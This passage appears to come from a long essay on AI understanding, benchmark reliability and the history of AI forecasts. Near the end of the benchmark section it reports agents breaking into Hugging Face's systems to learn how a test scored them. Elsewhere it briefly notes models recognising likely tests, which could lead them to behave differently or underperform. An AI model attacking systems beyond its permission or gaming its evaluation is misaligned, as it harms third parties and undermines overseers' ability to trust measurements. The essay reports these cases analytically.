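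*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how one of the company's Claude models writes verse. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The researchers found activity corresponding to "rabbit" before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". A model that chooses one token at a time can therefore still plan a few words ahead, although a rhyme is a much smaller plan than LeCun has in mind.

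The same researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced that activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. It was combining two facts rather than repeating a sentence. But Anthropic was studying its own product, and its methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions it tried. The model's account of how it reached an answer could also be wrong. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, but when asked how, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

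Asking a model whether it understands therefore tells us little about whether it does. Gurnee and colleagues claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that the internal representations a model can express in words work as a global workspace, a system that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. If so, language models are organised very differently from a store of phrases. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that a global workspace makes information conscious in people. A workspace in a language model would be evidence of consciousness only if Baars is right and this organisation is enough without a living body, which Seth doubts.

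If understanding is an ability, the Othello and Dallas experiments are evidence of a modest amount of it, because the models used their internal representations and gave different answers when those representations changed. Searle could reply that a board made of numbers is still only symbols. Bender and Koller could reply that meaning depends on what people intend. The Othello network learned from random games in which nobody was trying to win, so it learned which moves were legal without learning why anyone would make them.

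## What the capability measurements show, and how far to trust them

A probe of an Othello network shows how one small system handles one game. Researchers mostly have to rely on benchmarks to find out how much commercial models can do. Scores on tests of unfamiliar games, research mathematics and long programming tasks all rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such scores largely reflect how good developers have become at raising them.

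### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions, so they must work out what the controls do, which object they move and how to win. They might discover, for example, that one button turns a bar and another lengthens it. Later levels combine such discoveries into harder puzzles.

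The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people need h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as people do gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more. If a game has six levels weighted from 1 to 6, a model that plays the first level perfectly and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best models of March 2026 averaged less than 1 per cent, so they were making almost no progress.

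The same paper gives the human result as 100 per cent, but this means only that some people solved each game. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. The human baseline also seems to have become easier to match. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best result among ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed the level.

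| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. The March score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

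GPT-5.5 scored below 1 per cent and kept treating one of these games as if it might be Tetris or Frogger. With OpenAI's own settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games, but says it was wrong about the best models.

Astra's notes also bear on Marcus's claim that a mind needs rules with variables. The model invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3", and used it to track objects and plan several moves ahead. If Marcus is right, the model could write for itself at least some of the rules a mind needs.

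### What the harness contributes

In ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and some brief notes. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it began to lose the oldest moves too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what happened when the model kept its reasoning and old material was summarised instead of deleted. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. A person who forgot the plan after every move would also play badly, so the lower score understates what the model can do in ordinary use.

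Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An experiment with Duke University shows why. With a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues built a more general harness, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and checks its predictions against what happens. They report about 99 per cent on the public games, but ARC Prize has not verified this. They also replayed the low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score.

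GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with general settings of the kind Chollet accepts. With the same settings but its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent, far above its best result on the standard harness. Many news reports compared the 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises that comparison because Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a steep rise between July and September.

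### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch has kept nearly all of them unpublished. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set in September 2026.

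In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in the marking scheme could have held earlier scores down. But if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and the best model of 2025 had really solved every faulty problem, its score would have been about 47 per cent, so the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

A developer may have seen a benchmark's problems even if they are unpublished. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch withheld some. A high score on the withheld problems is therefore better evidence than the total score. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, since a model may guess a pattern that a mathematician would have to prove.

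### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of a task. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the results, which in a simple form is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\log_2 H-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's time horizon. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. For example, if H is 60 minutes and k is 0.6, the model will succeed at about 77 per cent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 23 per cent of tasks that take four hours.

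METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 60 minutes, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is at least a sixteenfold rise, or four doublings. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent, but a correction of that size makes little difference to the overall rise.

METR doesn't consider its present tasks reliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs a set that includes enough tasks the model can't do. If a model passed nearly everything in the set, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 might fit the results about equally well. A model with a 16-hour horizon would also fail about half of the tasks that take a person two working days, so an employer couldn't count on getting such work back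 finished. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, which much of an employee's work lacks.

### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith start with SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and the project's own tests decide whether it works. Developers usually reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best models reached about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that those solutions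 were in their training data.

Contamination raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It is about 82 of the 138 problems, or 16 per cent of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent, and a higher score would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

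A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code from companies. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it appeared, although similar models had scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith treat the gap as evidence of contamination but acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder. The two scores don't measure how much of the gap each cause explains.

Multiple-choice tests offer a neater way to detect memorisation. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked models to fill it in. Knowing chemistry isn't enough to work out which wrong answers an examiner wrote, so the commercial models that could supply the missing option had probably been trained on the question. But a review of 55 studies found that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in every case.

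Companies can also inflate their scores on leaderboards based on users' preferences by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Researchers found that some companies had done this privately on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 15 points above the versions' true level.

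Landgrebe and Smith see Goodhart's law behind all these cases. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tended to break down once governments used them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a school can raise its pupils' geography exam results by teaching them geography, or by teaching them just the rivers that come up every year.

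All this is a good reason to distrust any single score, especially on a public test. But Landgrebe and Smith themselves say it isn't evidence that machines lack the ability in question, let alone that they always will. They also grant that models still make measurable, though smaller, gains on tests designed to resist contamination.

### Questions that were not in the training data

Landgrebe and Smith predict that if examiners keep the questions secret and keep renewing them, machines will fail such tests because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". They published this on 9 October 2026, five weeks after ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's results, which they don't cite.

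Taken literally, the prediction was already false, since chatbots routinely answer messages nobody has written before. A more charitable reading is that machines cannot cope with new kinds of situation, and the ARC-AGI-3 games partly test this. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, and ARC Prize has kept 55 private for its own tests of commercial models and another 55 private for a competition.

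Commercial models usually run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send its games there and trust the companies not to train on them. The competition doesn't depend on this trust because, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the entries play undisclosed games without network access. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles, some of which are also kept private, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. These results are hard to explain by memorised answers.

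But the developers did know what sort of game to expect, so Goodhart's law still applies. A company can hire people to write thousands of similar games and train a model on them. Claude Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public, and its score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved much less on its predecessor. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic did.

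The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models fail whenever the answer is missing from their training data. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that models do much better on new problems of a familiar type than on problems of an unfamiliar type. People have this weakness too, so a fair test would have to measure how much worse it is in machines.

In such a test, sceptics and developers might work together, after a model's weights are final, to write tasks of kinds that no benchmark has used. They would run the model on a computer that its developer cannot reach. People who are also new to the tasks would get the same instructions, number of attempts and chance to take notes. In some tasks the rules would change halfway through without warning, since Landgrebe and Smith say that machines cannot handle a changing world. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this,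 because a game's rules stay fixed. Both sides would also write down beforehand which result would change their minds, because otherwise someone could always ask for another round of new questions. If people adapted to the new rules and the model didn't, this would support the current-limits claim. If the model did as well as people, the prediction would have failed.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, flagged likely tests more often than any other recent Claude model. This is a bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of capability. Identifying a likely test might lead a model to behave better than usual or perform below its ability, but that alone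 won't enable it to solve a problem it otherwise couldn't.

### Results that nobody had before

Open research problems avoid the usual kind of contamination, because an answer nobody has found cannot be in the training data. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, and Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that AI systems had solved some of them. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had actually done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of the problems, hadn't known about.

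OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The conjecture is that if a network of points and lines stays in one piece no matter which single line is cut, it has a collection of loops that together pass along each line exactly twice.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step. A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score or a convincing argument in English, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the title. Suppose a manuscript is meant to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its Lean statement is mistakenly that *some* even number is. Lean would accept 4 = 2 + 2 as proof, but the original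 claim, a famous open problem, would remain unproved.

OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors, so 722 is the number of manuscripts, not of confirmed theorems. The figure also doesn't show how often the model fails, because that depends on how many problems it tried. Faisal mentions a bigger claim, that Levent Alpöge used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A correct proof would be one of the great achievements of mathematics, but Faisal doesn't report that other mathematicians have confirmed it.

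Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One concerns how black holes form as certain imaginary universes heat up. A 1983 result showed that they form abruptly in large universes of this kind. In 2003 physicists began the calculation for very small ones but found it too laborious to finish. Anthropic says the model completed it largely on its own and found that black holes form abruptly there too. People had already posed the question and chosen a method, so this is better evidence of skill and persistence than of original ideas.

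In software security, we can compare a benchmark with real work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published security flaws, and it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, though its training data could have included descriptions of some. But Mozilla also uses the models to look for unreported flaws in its Firefox browser. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results. Help Net Security quotes this from Anthropic's launch material, so it isn't an independent assessment, but a bug is fairly easy to verify once found.

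### Research and an unplanned break-in

Research also involves deciding what to try and judging whether the result means anything, and here the evidence is less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents, programs that let a model take many actions in a row without waiting for a person. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but Kirgis and colleagues reported the failures, which a company announcing its model's discoveries has little reason to do.

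Anthropic describes a similar weakness in Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes. The same post reports METR's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast. Both findings can be true, because a model can save researchers a great deal of time on programming and experiments even if they still have to decide which results to believe.

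In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. The attack is dramatic evidence of the agents' ability, and contamination can't explain their success because no benchmark had set them this task. It was also an extreme case of Goodhart's law, in which the agents themselves targeted the measure.

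### Whether AGI has already arrived

In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* recounts, they note that people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They think machines should be judged the same way, and that language models have already passed harder tests than most people ever face.

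The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence. A gigantic table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could do any task at a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He also thinks it is reasonable to treat people and machines differently, just as a shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but not in a shop known to sell convincing imitations. Maudlin is right that good answers don't *prove* intelligence. But a stored table cannot explain how a model wins a game whose rules it has just discovered, so some other process must be producing the moves. Experiments on the models' internal workings, like those with Othello and Dallas, can help show what that process is. Maudlin goes further and describes language models as unintelligent systems that usually give good answers, which assumes the point that he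 and the *Nature* commentary disagree about.

Other critics think the commentary changes its standard. Daniel Story points out that it defines AGI by what humans can do, but then calls it biased to expect a machine to control a body. Will Conner suggests that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them as circumstances change. The commentary answers by comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. That is plausible for intelligence in the everyday sense, but not for the ability to do almost everything people can do, since people often have to decide what needs doing. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this with games whose goal the player has to discover. The best models of March 2026 could hardly play them, although this was partly due to the harness. The "almost all" claim was therefore hard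 to defend when the commentary appeared, but it has become easier to defend since.

The answer still depends on the definition of AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. When he gave Fable 5.2 a small USB keyboard with light-up keys and asked for a games console, it wrote six working games at the first attempt. He concluded that the model is "almost" AGI, because its abilities are uneven and it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported similar complaints from users of GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside the model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

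ARC Prize sets a higher standard than Mollick. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached it. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but its run on the standard harness cost about $475 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

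## Past AI booms and the record of predictions on both sides

ARC Prize forecast that people would remain more efficient than machines at its games, and was proved wrong about six months later. Forecasts about AI have been failing since the 1950s, and many promised too much. Three times, governments or companies paid for AI work because of such promises, then lost patience and stopped the funding. People in the field call the period after such a cut an AI winter, and many sceptics expect the present boom to end in another.

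### Three earlier booms

The first boom was in machine translation. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that turned Russian sentences into English, and one headline called it a "robot brain". The computer had a vocabulary of 250 words, and it translated 49 sentences that its makers had chosen in advance. A person needs to know at least 8,000 word families (groups such as "help", "helped" and "helpful") to follow most written English. But the CIA and other government agencies badly wanted quick translations of Russian documents, and for a decade they paid researchers who predicted imminent breakthroughs.

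Words with several meanings were a major obstacle to machine translation. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on it himself, gave the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. In 1966 a committee of the US National Research Council, known as ALPAC, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and largely stopped funding it. ALPAC was right about the programs of 1966, but Bar-Hillel's much broader claim was wrong, since current language models easily interpret the sentence correctly.

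In Britain, the council that funded university science asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. In his 1973 report he wrote that the field had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives", and he put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans but 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans, far too many to check one by one. Lighthill concluded that methods which worked on toy problems would become too slow to use on real ones. McCarthy answered that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the start. AI research then survived at only a few British universities until 1983, when a £350 million government computing programme began funding it again.

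The third boom was in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One of them, XCON, saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million in six years. By 1985 companies were spending over a billion dollars on AI. Many bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the favourite programming language of American AI researchers. At a conference in 1984 Roger Schank, whose story programs Searle had criticised, warned that business enthusiasm was out of control. The term "AI winter", modelled on "nuclear winter", comes from that discussion.

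Three years later, ordinary workstations could run Lisp well for less money, and the half-billion-dollar market for Lisp machines collapsed within a year. The expert systems still worked, but they proved expensive to update and could make absurd mistakes in unusual cases.

These winters hurt budgets more than research. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the first winter. He concluded that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s.

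### The hype cycle

People in the technology industry often say that disappointment is just a stage. They usually have in mind the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, drew in 1995. As Gartner describes it, a breakthrough or product launch attracts attention, and expectations peak before there is much proof that the technology works as promised. Early customers then report poor returns, and interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". If the technology recovers, it climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a plateau where it is simply useful.

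Railways fit the curve well. British investors lost fortunes when railway shares crashed in the 1840s, but the companies used the money they had raised to build the tracks. Many other technologies don't fit. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* cites cloud computing and solar power, which spread without a bust, and carbon nanotubes, which lost their appeal and haven't regained it. The magazine traced technologies through Gartner's past charts, added its own data, and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole cycle. It also estimated that six in ten of those that enter the trough never come out.

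If both estimates are right, about half of all the technologies enter the trough, and four in ten of those, or a fifth of the total, recover. So a fall in enthusiasm doesn't show that a technology will recover, as believers in the cycle assume, or that it is finished.

The data behind these estimates are poor, because Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. Gerard, a critic of the model, points out that some technologies vanish from one year's chart to the next. The smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without having been at the peak. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of the charts, and his firm, Icon Ventures, says their predictions held up "not that well".

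Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* puts generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the trough that follows the peak of hype. Gartner (2026) reported in October that only 17 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents, though more than 60 per cent expected to do so within two years. It also expected companies to cancel over 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of other projects companies cancel.

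### Will this boom end like the others?

The sceptics' argument from history is short:

1. Past AI booms ended in disappointment.
2. This is an AI boom.
3. Therefore it will probably end in disappointment too.

Three cases are very few. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a rule for estimating a probability from a short record. If something has happened s times in n trials, and nothing else is known about how likely it is, the chance that it happens next time is

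$$P=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For three disappointments in three booms, the rule gives 4/5, or 80 per cent, but the answer depends on what counts as a boom. Investment in neural networks also rose steeply after 2012. Cross's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, published in The Economist, reported that many people felt let down by 2020. No winter followed, and investment rose much further after ChatGPT appeared two years later. The figure stays at 80 per cent if those years count as the start of the present boom, but falls to 67 per cent if they count as a separate boom, because that makes three disappointments in four.

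Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials are alike, and this boom differs from the earlier ones in who pays. A few government agencies paid for most of the early research, so one unfavourable report could end it. Expert systems were sold to companies, and far fewer people used them than use AI now. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that some 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. No single report could end this boom, but wide use doesn't guarantee that businesses will get what they hoped for, and the same article describes many bosses as disappointed with their companies' progress.

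Researchers can also measure what machines can do much better than they could in 1954. The Georgetown demonstration used sentences its makers had picked, whereas ARC Prize tests models on games it keeps private. Contamination and training for the test are still problems, but a rehearsed demonstration is now harder to mistake for a general ability.

The predictions have repeatedly come from people who want money. The roboticist Hans Moravec said that American researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had promised their military funders too much, fallen short, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal. Today's AI companies also have to raise money repeatedly, and a company that forecasts modest progress may lose investors to a more optimistic competitor. Consultants have an interest in large numbers too. Cross cites a forecast by the professional-services firm PwC that AI would add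 $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. These incentives are a good reason to discount such forecasts, but they don't show by how much.

The argument's conclusion also depends on what "disappointment" means. History gives some support to the prediction that investors will expect too much and then cut back, much less to the idea that the technology will prove useless, and none to the claim that machines cannot match the brain. Machine translation failed in the 1960s and is now widely available on phones. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt predicted that his perceptron, an early neural network, might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages. Researchers largely abandoned such networks after 1969, but descendants of the perceptron now do all three.

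### What the optimists predicted

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, though people may disagree about how important it was. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon and Newell were right that both things would happen, but they took about four times as long as predicted.

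Herbert Simon's best-known prediction, made in a 1965 book on automation, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 they still could not. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is weak evidence of what he believed, but it does show what readers were being told.

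Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by the end of 2020. General Motors' Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, but one dragged a pedestrian along the street in 2023, and the company closed the service the next year. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carried paying passengers in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to serve twice as many cities in 2026.

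The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that even Waymo's cars are not what the industry promised, because people still help them. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and so many cars requested help at once that they blocked junctions. The need for human help affects the cost of the service and limits how much the cars can do alone. But passengers still cross the city with nobody in the driver's seat, which contradicts the flat claim that driverless taxis would never work.

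*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it gives many numbers for specific dates. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo led the team that wrote it. They are optimistic only about the speed of progress, which they think may end in catastrophe. In the story, AI takes over the work of programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. They included so much detail to make the story specific, even though each added detail made the whole less likely to come true.

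Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable ones at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario expected to take a year would take about 18 months. The group predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

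In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because they had since dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also admitted that the scenario's prediction for mid-2026, that China would bring its AI companies together in one project, looked wrong.

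Grading your own predictions leaves room for choices like these. The scenario's authors had published a graph predicting how fast the length of tasks AI could finish would grow, but it contained an error. Progress was at 66 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against the published graph, and 104 per cent when measured against a corrected version of the model behind it. AI Futures Project honestly reports both figures, but supporters and critics can each quote the accurate figure that suits them. So far, the record suggests that the scenario's predictions were too early but roughly right in direction. It can't yet show whether the scenario was right about superintelligence, the prediction that made it famous.

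### What the sceptics predicted

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no computer could yet play decent chess, and he reported with some pleasure that a ten-year-old had beaten a leading program. His description was accurate at the time but out of date within about two years, and in 1967 he lost to a program called Mac Hack. People often misreport him as having claimed that a computer would never play good chess, and he complained about this afterwards.

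Dreyfus also predicted that AI based on hand-written rules would soon run into its limits, and he was right when most of the field was wrong. In 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." Five years later Krizhevsky's network started a new boom with a method that Dreyfus's main objection didn't cover.

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay in the magazine Nautilus called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that making models bigger was not curing their problems with truthfulness and reasoning, and that developers would need to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He can claim some credit, because language models still make things up, and much of the later progress came from new kinds of training and from letting models run programs, as well as from size. The title is broader than the argument, and if it means that systems built on neural networks were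 about to stop improving, it was badly wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the steep gains on games and mathematics came after that. Marcus gave no date or score that would have counted against him, so his supporters and critics can both go on citing the essay.

The essay's opening criticism was also fair. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but radiologists were still at work six years later.

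LeCun made a more testable claim on a podcast in January 2022. When someone pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too. LeCun said he believed no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By the following year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. They can also answer the same question about a cup on a tray or a cat on a rug, so they are not just repeating his example, which had become famous and could have entered the training data. LeCun was wrong about what text contains, but his broader prediction, that learning from text is not enough for planning physical work, has held up better. According to Brooks, no robot has yet reliably shown that it can help an elderly person out of bed.

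Brooks has the most systematic record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to mark them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". For instance, he predicted that no robot would carry parcels from a van to inside the front door before 2028, and there is still no plausible demonstration of one.

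Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them hard to get wrong. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the thing happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. It is wrong only if the thing happens before 2028, so it can show that a forecaster was too cautious about timing but not that he was too hopeful. This makes it less surprising that the errors he finds are mostly optimistic, since in those cases he had also given a latest date or simply expected more.

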